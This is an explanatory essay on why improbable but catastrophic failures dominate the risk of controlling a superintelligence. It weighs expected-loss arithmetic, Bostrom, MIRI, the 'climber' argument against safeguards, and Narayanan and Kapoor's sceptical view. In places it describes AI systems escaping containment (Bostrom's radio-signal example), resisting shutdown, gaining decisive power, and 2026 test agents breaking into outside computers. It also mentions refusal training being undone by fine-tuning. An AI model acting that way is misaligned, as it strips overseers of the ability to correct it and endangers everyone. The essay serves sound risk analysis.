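# Why tail risk dominates the problem of controlling a superintelligence

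## The argument and its terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one yet. The control problem is how to ensure that a system more capable than its overseers acts as they intend, or that they can stop it when it does not. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm, such as training a system towards acceptable goals, monitoring its behaviour, isolating it from networks, or keeping the means to shut it down. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided safeguards into those that limit what a system can do and those that shape its goals. He argued that developers must have them working before the system becomes superintelligent, because a system already more powerful than its developers would stop them from adding safeguards.

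Careful design might prevent almost every failure of control. According to the argument, the few remaining failures still matter more than all the others together, because one of them could be an irreversible disaster.

The argument depends on expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10. Tail risk is the risk from outcomes that are improbable but extremely harmful, and is named after the thin ends, or tails, of a probability graph. Usually the tail adds little to expected loss because its outcomes are so rare. Sometimes, though, those outcomes are so harmful that they contribute more to expected loss than all other outcomes together, which is called tail dominance.

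### The argument in five steps

1. A failure of control over a superintelligence could be extremely large, up to the death of everyone alive.
2. The failure could be irreversible: afterwards people could no longer correct the system or recover what they had lost.
3. Nobody can show that a safeguard, or any set of safeguards, is flawless. Some residual risk therefore remains after all of them are in place.
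4. The possible loss is so large that this small remaining chance makes up most of the expected loss.
5. Policy should therefore centre on that chance.

The claims about size and permanence both depend on an assumption about how power would shift. Bostrom thinks the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead great enough to let it dominate the world. After that, he writes, "any attempt to stop it will fail". He separates benign failures, such as a project that runs out of money, from malignant ones, which end in existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Benign failures can happen many times, but a malignant failure can happen at most once because it removes the opportunity to try again. Engineers normally make a technology safe by studying its accidents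 and redesigning it, and nobody could do that after a malignant failure.

Bostrom illustrates the claim about safeguards with an AI that engineers have cut off from every network and left without a robotic arm to move. It might still send radio signals by shuffling the electrons in its circuits in particular patterns. A metal mesh around the machine would block the signals, but only if somebody had thought of that risk, and Bostrom wonders how many equally subtle holes nobody has thought of.

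That is a reason to set the chance of a hidden flaw above zero, but not a reason to set it at 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 100 million. Arguing from residual risk to expected loss requires an estimate of that chance, or at least a lower bound, because a chance can be greater than zero and still too small to matter. How small is too small depends on what the risk is weighed against.

### A worked example

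The figures that follow are invented. They illustrate the arithmetic and estimate nothing about the real world.

Suppose that ordinary failures of advanced AI systems, such as crashes, bad medical advice and faulty equipment, kill 1,000 people a year, and that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic loss of control that would kill all 8 billion people. The expected deaths from the catastrophe are 8 billion times 1/10,000, or 800,000 a year, compared with 1,000 from ordinary failures. The catastrophe therefore accounts for about 99.9% of expected deaths, even though it is very unlikely to happen in any given year.

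The break-even chance of catastrophe, at which both kinds of failure contribute equally to the expected loss, is the ordinary loss divided by the catastrophic one. Here that is 1,000 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 8 million. The catastrophe dominates at any higher chance.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths a year from catastrophe | Share of all expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 99.9% |
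| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 89% |
| 1 in 8 million | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 7% |

The larger the possible loss, the smaller the chance at which it starts to dominate, which the philosopher Huw Price sums up as "big bang, low bar". If the worst failure killed 8 million people instead of 8 billion, the break-even chance would rise to 1 in 8,000, and a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would no longer be enough for tail dominance. If the catastrophe still killed everyone but ordinary failures killed 100,000 people a year, a hundred times the number assumed, the break-even chance would be 1 in 80,000, and a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would still be enough. The example allows only two sizes of loss. A more realistic model would include everything in between, and it might have a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they grow larger. The economist Martin Weitzman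 treated that case in a well-known theorem.

Decision theorists have rules for choosing without probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes one called superdominance, which favors an action if its worst outcome is at least as good as the other action's best outcome, and it does strictly better in at least one possible state of the world. Refraining from building a superintelligence does not meet this standard, because a superintelligence that worked as intended might bring benefits that refraining could never match. Anyone arguing from tail dominance therefore has to defend an estimate of the chance, however rough, and in the example that estimate has to exceed 1 in 8 million.

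### Where the loss lies and what to do about it

The first four steps concern how expected loss is distributed across outcomes. People who agree on the sizes and probabilities of the possible losses should calculate the same figure by multiplying them, whatever their politics. The fifth step concerns what to do, which multiplication alone cannot determine.

The example shows why the two are easy to confuse. Abolishing every ordinary failure would save 1,000 lives a year. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by 1/800 of its current value would save the same number in expectation. If measures that do this exist and are cheap, the case for them is overwhelming. But a programme that left the chance at exactly 1 in 10,000 would save nobody, even if it addressed the source of 99.9% of the expected loss.

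The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, contains a public version of the step from loss to policy. The 23 principles came out of a conference at Asilomar in California, and some 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed them. Under principle 21, the Risks Principle, risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must receive "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". The California Legislature's resolution *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) reprints the principle verbatim.

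The principle depends on the word "commensurate", which some of the people closest to the subject disliked from the start. Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, put the principle to six AI researchers and philosophers. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to align superintelligent systems with human intentions, objected that it left out tractability. He said attention should be proportional to "the expected usefulness of the attention", and that a smaller risk sometimes deserves more of it because nobody can make much progress on the larger one. Soares was not sceptical about the danger. His objection is correct as a point about allocation, so the dominance of tail risk cannot set a budget on its own.

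Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University raised a different worry in the same article. He could not tell whether "commensurate" referred to the probability of a harm, its severity or the product of the two, and he feared that the huge numbers in an expected-value calculation would "break the formula every time". His illustration was a catastrophe affecting everyone in the world with a probability of 0.000001 percent, or 1 in 100 million. If taken as a yearly chance in the invented example, that gives 80 expected deaths, fewer than the ordinary failures cause. The formula therefore does not break every time, since even with 8 billion lives at stake it gives the smaller weight to a sufficiently remote catastrophe. Lin's worry is much stronger if the loss includes all the people who would otherwise have lived in future centuries, because the break-even chance then falls towards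 zero.

The word "centre" in the fifth step relies on a further, unstated assumption that work on catastrophe competes with work on ordinary failures. The two may not compete, because some research, such as finding ways for machine-learning systems to explain what they have learned, serves both goals. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Conn that people need such techniques. A doctor who gets a recommendation from a medical system wants to be able to ask why, and Weld said people would need the same kind of explanation before they could trust a system with general intelligence.

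Weld also doubted that intelligence is the right thing to watch in the near term. Knight Capital's automated trading system was far less intelligent than AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, yet it lost $440 million in forty-five minutes, while AlphaGo harmed nobody. The important factor was how much the system could do without human intervention. He thought narrow systems could also be catastrophic if foolishly deployed, which would mean that they carry tail risk too.

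A person can accept the stakes without opposing the technology. Bostrom told the *Financial Times*, in *Artificial intelligence* (2016), that it would be "a tragedy if this kind of superintelligence were never developed". An argument from tail dominance to a particular policy must also consider the policy's drawbacks, how far it would lower the chance of catastrophe, and whether expected loss is the right guide when that chance is very small.

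### Who argues from a small probability

Only some of those who warn about superintelligence make the small-probability argument, though people often attribute it to all of them. Several of the best known argue from a large probability.

The worry about control predates attempts to quantify the risk. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not estimate the probability that this condition would fail.

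Bostrom, who quotes that passage, comes closer to the small-probability argument. He writes that because an intelligence explosion would carry major existential risks, the prospect would deserve "the utmost seriousness" even if people knew it had "but a moderately small probability of coming to pass", and he adds that they do not know this. The small probability here is that of the explosion, not of losing control once it has happened. Bostrom calls existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. Gregor Betz (2017) makes the same distinction in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument in formal notation, where the explosion is "a serious possibility" and catastrophe is the plausible default if it comes. Bostrom's readers have sometimes merged the two into a claim that safeguards would probably work but might fail,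 which is more optimistic than his view.

The argument appears in its simplest form in the responses to the Risks Principle. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Conn that "even a small probability of existential risk becomes very impactful" once one multiplies it by all the people affected. Bart Selman of Cornell University said that AI scientists disagree about the size of the risk but that he was "quite certain it's not zero", and that even a small probability of a very large harm deserved serious work. He wanted a subcommunity of researchers, "not everybody", to do that work, a much more modest proposal than centring policy on the risk.

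Weld agreed to the principle with some unease, because he thought it assumed that AI had a *significant* probability of posing an existential risk. Soares accepted this premise and wanted it stated openly, as a separate claim that many methods of building superhuman AI, including the default ones, "pose appreciable existential risks".

MIRI has since gone much further. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, has long objected to justifying work on existential risk by tiny probabilities of enormous harm, and he and Soares hold that catastrophe is likely. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It reports that the institute's research leadership would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response.

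MIRI's argument shares the claims about size and irreversibility with the five-step argument from small probabilities, but differs on safeguards. In the small-probability argument, developers have worked carefully and a flaw may still remain. MIRI claims that developers have no method for giving a system the goals they intend, because training shapes observable behaviour but provides no way to put particular goals inside the system or to verify that they are there. Showing that people should ignore very small probabilities would therefore not refute MIRI's argument, and someone can accept the small-probability argument while thinking that 90% is far too high.

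Other prominent estimates fall in between. MIRI reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has offered 10% as a reasonable figure for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, estimated a chance of more than 10% that AI systems kill all humans in the next ten years. Spread evenly over 20 years, Hinton's lower figure comes to roughly 1 in 190 a year, some fifty times the chance in the invented example, and "tail risk" is already a strained description of a chance that high.

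Two widely signed statements on AI risk include no probability of catastrophe. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call, since signed by more than 106,000 people, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". A signatory could believe that the chance of catastrophe is 90%, or that it is 1 in 10,000 and that this is still too high.

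## How large and how lasting a failure could be

The catastrophe dominated the worked example because it killed 8 billion people. That number expresses the argument's first premise as a quantity, and it does not follow from the definition of superintelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures might threaten civilisation, warns that superhuman performance on cognitive tasks does not by itself establish an existential danger. Anyone who claims such a danger has to connect the system's abilities to a deployment, identify a plausible failure or misuse, trace the consequences, and show separately that they are permanent.

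### From capability to damage

A system can only damage what it can reach, and more capable systems tend to get more access because they are more useful with it. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk on artificial superintelligence, Michael Nielsen (2025) points out that personal assistants, trading systems and military robots work better when they can act on their own. Developers and investors therefore have a reason to let them. The Soviet Union went much further when it designed its Dead Hand system to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders.

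Speed matters too, since people need time to notice a failure and step in. Trading algorithms contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. A superintelligence could act even faster, and in many places at once. Nielsen argues that whoever can make one such mind can make a million of them and run each a thousand times faster. Any copies would presumably share the original's flaws.

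Switching the system off might end even a fast and widespread failure, but Nielsen thinks this is unrealistic. He compares it to turning off Facebook and X, which a society would struggle to do even if it decided they did more harm than good, because so much depends on them and powerful interests have grown up around them. The same obstacle would exist for an AI system that didn't defend itself, and one with its own goals might also fight back. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself.

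Finally, people might lose the chance to learn from the first mistake. Societies usually allow an innovation and deal with its problems as they appear. Nielsen says this approach struggled with asbestos, leaded petrol and climate change but worked for thousands of other innovations, and he expects it to work for AI in the short term. The approach requires that capabilities improve slowly enough for institutions to keep up, and that people can still respond after the first serious failure. They could not respond after what Bostrom calls a malignant failure, which can happen only once.

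People can interrupt this sequence by restricting what a system can access, limiting what it can execute, reviewing its actions and containing its failures. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, such measures may lower the risk while preserving useful cognitive performance, and greater capability may itself strengthen safeguards. The likely damage therefore depends on how people deploy a system as well as how clever it is.

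### Large harm and irreversible harm

Access and speed mainly affect how much harm a failure does, while resistance to correction and the loss of a second attempt mainly affect whether people can recover. A failure can be large without being irreversible. The Flash Crash was enormous in dollars, but prices recovered most of the loss the same day. An AI failure that killed a million people would be far worse than any industrial accident so far, yet the survivors could switch the system off, find out what went wrong and decide whether to build another. But a system could also take over a country's finances, communications and weapons without killing anybody, and people might never get control back.

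Deaths are permanent in any disaster, so a failure counts as irreversible here if people lose the ability to correct the system or to rebuild. This can be hard to judge at the time. Nielsen notes that a catastrophe that killed "only" hundreds of millions of people might cause wars, infrastructure breakdown or ecological collapse, which could later lead to extinction. The AI failures on record, including the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during tests, did limited harm by this standard, and people could still correct the systems afterwards.

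### The doomed climber

If more powerful systems fail more destructively, a safeguard that postpones the first failure might do more harm than good. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) present an argument against safety work based on this idea. They begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher before she falls. A fall now would break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be irresponsible to give her the chalk.

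The version about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. The expected level of power at the first failure is higher with safeguards than without them.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

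It follows that nobody should provide the safeguards. The premises allow for luck, since the climber might land on pillows or on spikes and a more powerful AI might help people build better defences. Expected harm can still rise with the climber's height or the AI's power. The argument does not rule out every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not obviously make them more dangerous later.

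Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion. They sort the possible replies into optimism, mitigation and holism.

Optimists reject the first premise. They think safeguards can improve fast enough to prevent the failure altogether. It would not help merely to make failures rarer, because by the argument's own logic a longer wait makes the next failure worse. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and if the possible damage has no limit, safety has to come arbitrarily close to perfect. The three philosophers see three obstacles to this:

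- *Bottlenecking.* Every safeguard passes through something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a device for cutting the power. That puts a realistic ceiling on its reliability.
- *The perfection barrier.* Precision gets harder and harder to improve. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times harder again. Doing damage takes no such precision.
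- *Equilibrium fluctuation.* Powerful AI might work on safety too, so that protection keeps pace with danger on average. The balance would still vary from one moment to the next. Superman may usually be stronger than Lex Luthor, but if both keep growing, disaster comes the first time Luthor is ahead, and it is worse the later that happens.

Mitigation, which means limiting the damage from a failure, targets the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same obstacles apply, and that undoing harm takes more precision than causing it. Throwing a rock into a pond is enough to make a ripple, for example, but cancelling the ripple takes very fine control. They add that mitigation could make the timing of failures more variable, which raises the average damage when damage rises steeply with power. Suppose damage equals the square of the power level. A system that always fails at level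 5 does 25 units of damage. One that is equally likely to fail at level 1 or level 9 has the same average level but does 41 units of damage on average.

They concede that climbing with handles fixed to the rock "could be a great idea", even though the climber would go higher. The handles would make a fall less likely, and she could grab them on the way down to slow herself.

Holists look beyond the first failure, and some hope that a more serious one would teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues answer with a climbing analogy in which, if using chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. Other holists think the benefits of AI, such as cures and scientific breakthroughs, could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this is a gamble, because every possible long-term benefit has a competing possible harm.

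A third group of holists thinks the worst will happen whatever anyone does. They can appeal to a story about a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack will then be the bigger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues respond that nobody can be so certain about AI. A superintelligence might ignore humanity, and AI that seemed safe might attract funding that brought the catastrophe forward.

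### Whether the argument against safeguards succeeds

The philosophers say that holists challenge the third premise, but the story of the village is a stronger objection to the second, because the size of the first disaster is a poor guide to how badly things go overall. Broken bones end a climb, but an AI failure that killed 10,000 people might not end AI development. If developers repaired the system and carried on, the world would suffer the small disaster and then the large one, and withholding the safeguard would have gained nothing. Repeating the reasoning for every climb does not fix this, because it helps only if each early fall sends the climber back to the ground. The argument therefore works only if small disasters reliably stop or slow AI development, which is a prediction about politics and business that the obstacles have no bearing on.

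The first premise is also stronger than the obstacles justify. Fallible bottlenecks are a reason to expect some residual risk, but not certain failure. For example, a yearly risk that started at 1% and halved every year would add up to less than 2% over all time.

Safeguards can still do more harm than good even if eventual failure is not certain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a weak system without safeguards is sure to fail and kill 10,000 people, after which everyone gives up on the technology. With safeguards, the system gets through that stage, becomes far more powerful, and then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss rises from 10,000 deaths to 8 million, and the safeguards would reduce expected deaths overall only if they brought the chance below 1 in 800,000. So the severity premise gives the climber argument real force even without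 certain failure, provided the early accident would have ended the project.

How far the third premise holds depends on the safeguard. The best real example of chalk may be reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Nielsen says this method made ChatGPT much more polite and was crucial to its success, which helped to start a heavily funded race towards superintelligence. A pause in development is nothing like chalk, because it keeps AI at its current level.

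Some safety work resembles the handles. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI development, danger rises with capability, much as the climber argument supposes, but safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later level of capability. If developers slow down, they reach each level knowing more about safety, but they also spend more months there. Delay reduces the total risk only if the added knowledge lowers it by more than the extra months raise it.

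*Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of safety measures that make AI systems behave worse, cites the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that seat-belt laws were associated with more aggressive driving, which partly offset the protection. The climber argument works only if the side effect is larger than the protection.

Its conclusion is therefore right about some safeguards but wrong as a general claim. It holds for a measure that leads developers to build much stronger systems, barely lowers the chance that those systems fail, and prevents a small accident that would have stopped the developers. The abstract of the journal version, *AI safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025, *Philosophical Studies*), keeps the three assumptions about failure, power and safeguards and the three obstacles, and claims that "certain" safety measures may make existential risk worse.

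Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's article has no citations in Scopus, according to the University of Hong Kong's record, so the closest thing to a debate about it was in the comments on its abstract on the GreaterWrong forum. One commenter asked whether the argument assumed its conclusion. Another objected that it overlooked pausing AI development, which he took to be the central safety proposal. A third, who had proposed alignment methods, thought the article's criticism applied to his methods.

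### Slow diffusion and resilience

The climber argument assumes that a more capable AI is a more dangerous one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, dispute this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies and distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products. Each stage has speed limits, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to remain in control, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

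Narayanan and Kapoor's position rests on a distinction between intelligence and power. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, they deny that intelligence automatically gives a system control over its environment. They doubt, for example, that AI will become meaningfully better than people at forecasting geopolitical events. The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, considers this distinction central to the disagreement. People who worry about superintelligence treat greater capability as more or less the same as greater power, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation determine how much power a capable system gets.

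If they are right, most of the steps from capability to catastrophe no longer follow, because slow adoption limits what AI systems can reach, gives people time to react, and lets many small failures happen before any large one could. Narayanan still held this view in 2026. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he told Yascha Mounk that many bottlenecks separate an increase in capability from its effects, good or bad. He also called existential threats a valid worry and said he was glad people were researching them.

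Their other defence is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, which bears directly on irreversibility. They developed it in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Automated tools that anyone can download have been finding software vulnerabilities at superhuman scale for years, but they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they protect. A biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how as well as information, and governments can screen orders for synthetic biology and track access to dangerous materials. In a set of slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

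In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that slow diffusion cannot limit the damage from misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Only resilience can limit that damage. They admit that the transition to an internet full of malware was painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI could upset the balance again and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they call governments' investment in resilience underwhelming so far.

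A system that escapes from a developer's own computers would not have to wait for people to adopt it. Past successes against hackers are weak evidence of how defenders would fare against an opponent that can outthink them and adapt to whatever they do. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that no such opponent is coming, so the dispute again depends on whether capability brings power.

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, raised related doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argued that people dominate other animals less because of individual intelligence than because of knowledge and tools that they share and build up over generations. A more intelligent AI might therefore gain a smaller advantage over people, who already have that knowledge and those tools, than the comparison with animals suggests. She also thought that the usual case for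 catastrophe must be missing something, because it seems to apply equally to corporations. They can do far more than any individual and may pursue goals that differ from humanity's, yet they have not destroyed the world. The comparison is useful, but corporations differ from AI systems in that they consist of people who can refuse an order or report a crime, and they cannot copy their best employees.

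### Danger without loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor find it reassuring that people will stay in control. Nielsen thinks control is the wrong focus, because the danger lies in the power a superintelligence confers, whoever wields it. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. It had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific expertise. According to the historian Charles Townshend, police found enough sarin in its possession to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that AI could give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

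An obedient superintelligence would make this worse if the wrong person gave the orders. Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo that training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce pandemic agents. Nielsen also expects militaries and many open-source groups to want systems with fewer restrictions than consumer products. He does not deny that a superintelligence might escape control, and he accepts that alignment work reduces some risks. He objects that alignment work also makes AI easier to sell, which brings dangerous capabilities closer while leaving society no better prepared for them.

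How bad a failure could be depends on whether Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Nielsen explains it as the question of whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity. Nobody knows of one, but a possible candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. Some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognise them. If a recipe exists, a superintelligence might find it centuries before people would. Nielsen admits that the case depends partly on toy models. He compares it to the early debate over climate change, when the scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they believed different simple models.

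He thinks the best sceptical response is the hope that institutions, helped by AI, would cope. But he questions the timing, because experts can misjudge how suddenly a technology will arrive. Admiral William Leahy, for example, had taught physics and chemistry, yet he assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

The objection strengthens the claim about size, because an extreme loss could then happen without a failure of control. It also means that even a complete solution to the control problem would remove only part of the tail risk, since people could still use the system to kill.

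### A capped catastrophe

In the opening example, ordinary failures killed 1,000 people a year, and the yearly chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000. If the sceptics are right that something limits the damage, and the catastrophe can kill at most 1 million people, it adds at most 100 expected deaths a year (1,000,000 × 1/10,000). That is about 9% of the total, so the tail no longer dominates, even though the safeguards are no better and the catastrophe is no less likely. At this probability, the catastrophe would have to kill 10 million people to match the ordinary failures.

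A cap on how bad a failure could be would also weaken the climber argument. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that once a fall is fatal, extra height makes it no worse. They doubt that the harm from AI has such a limit, because a system might do things worse than killing everyone, such as torturing people forever.

The cap on losses has to cover the whole disaster, however long it lasts. If the system killed 1 million people every year for a century because no one could stop it, the total would be 100 million deaths. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a disaster beginning in a given year, the expected loss for that year would be 10,000 deaths. Sceptics who rely on a cap therefore also need the failure to be reversible.

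They also need to be very sure of the cap. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the cap of 1 million deaths holds and a 1% chance that nothing limits the damage and everyone dies. The expected loss is then about 8,100 deaths a year, and the tail dominates again.

| If the catastrophe happens | Expected deaths a year | Share of all expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| It kills 8 billion people | 800,000 | 99.9% |
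| It kills 1 million people | 100 | 9% |
| It kills 1 million people a year for 100 years | 10,000 | 91% |
| 99% chance that it kills 1 million, 1% chance that it kills 8 billion | about 8,100 | 89% |

Ordinary failures account for most of the loss only if the chance that the cap fails is below about 1 in 900. A sceptic could loosen that requirement by also disputing the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. If it were 1 in a million, even the last row of the table would come to only 81 expected deaths. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate either probability. They write that they have described what they see as the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. A forecast of the median is compatible with almost any view of the worst 1 in 900 outcomes.

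## Why a safety assessment cannot rule out its own errors

A developer might try to calculate the probability that Narayanan and Kapoor leave open. Suppose its experts study a new system and put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure depends on reasoning that might contain a mistake none of them noticed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how much this possibility matters when a reported risk is tiny and the stakes are enormous. Its test case is a particle collider, but the reasoning applies to any safety assessment.

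### The flawed-argument formula

Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. The experts have estimated P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound, but everyone else wants to know P(X), the probability of catastrophe whether or not it is.

A catastrophe can happen in two ways, with the argument sound or with it flawed. The two exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

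P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying that to both terms gives the formula:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the total risk, while the possibility that the argument is sound adds slightly less than one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk, and about 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if the report had called the catastrophe impossible, the total would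 still be one in a million, because the risk is zero only if the argument is sound.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious errors, because many never lead to a retraction. It is a rough guide, since physics safety reports differ from typical biomedical papers, and they accept that researchers in the hard sciences may make fewer mistakes. No comparable record exists for the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, which they admit is usually harder to estimate.

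Allowing for a flawed argument makes little difference when the estimated risk is already substantial, since it might only raise an estimate of 10% to 10.001%. It also matters little when the stakes are low. An extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves investigation, but the same extra chance of a house fire does not.

### Errors in theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three conditions. The background theory must be adequate (T), the model that applies it to the case must be adequate (M), and the calculations must be correct (C). "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is adequate for many problems but not for the orbits of electrons. The probability that all three conditions hold is:

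P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The middle term depends on the theory because a model is less likely to be adequate if the theory behind it is wrong. If each of the three terms were 99.9%, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of a flaw.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of a failed theory. He used the planet's temperature and the rate at which heat flows through rock to calculate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Radioactive decay also heats the Earth, but nobody had discovered it yet, so checking his calculations more carefully would not have revealed the mistake.

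The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were experts in a hard science who knew that the stakes were high. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that turned out to supply most of the energy, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

Calculation errors can be embarrassingly simple. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Different organisations had written them, and Ord and colleagues think dividing work this way makes such errors more likely. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on them. Risk analysts have more time to check their work and are probably better at arithmetic, but they seem unlikely to be many orders of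 magnitude more accurate. Ord and colleagues therefore consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in a simple calculation.

### The collider case

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York, some people worried it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. In 1999 physicists put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument relied on cosmic rays, which constantly cause similar collisions in space without visibly destroying stars. It had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of a flaw.

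The collider's safety report did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years on the strength of that report. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than the report assumed, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which still supported the conclusion that the collider was safe.

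The Large Hadron Collider, at CERN near Geneva, raised a similar worry about black holes. The law professor Johnson (2017) shows in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* how the case for the collider's safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that this collider might, under certain assumptions. CERN replied in a 2003 report that any black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. The next year a respected physicist questioned whether Hawking radiation was real, and CERN stopped relying on it. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano produced a new, more complex safety argument.

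Johnson also doubts that the assessors were independent. All five members of CERN's safety group, including Mangano, worked in CERN's own theory division. Another member, John Ellis, later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". The assessors also needed to know some physics that experiments at the collider might reveal, such as whether black holes evaporate. Anyone assessing a superintelligence in advance would have the same difficulty, since the best evidence of how it behaves would come from building it.

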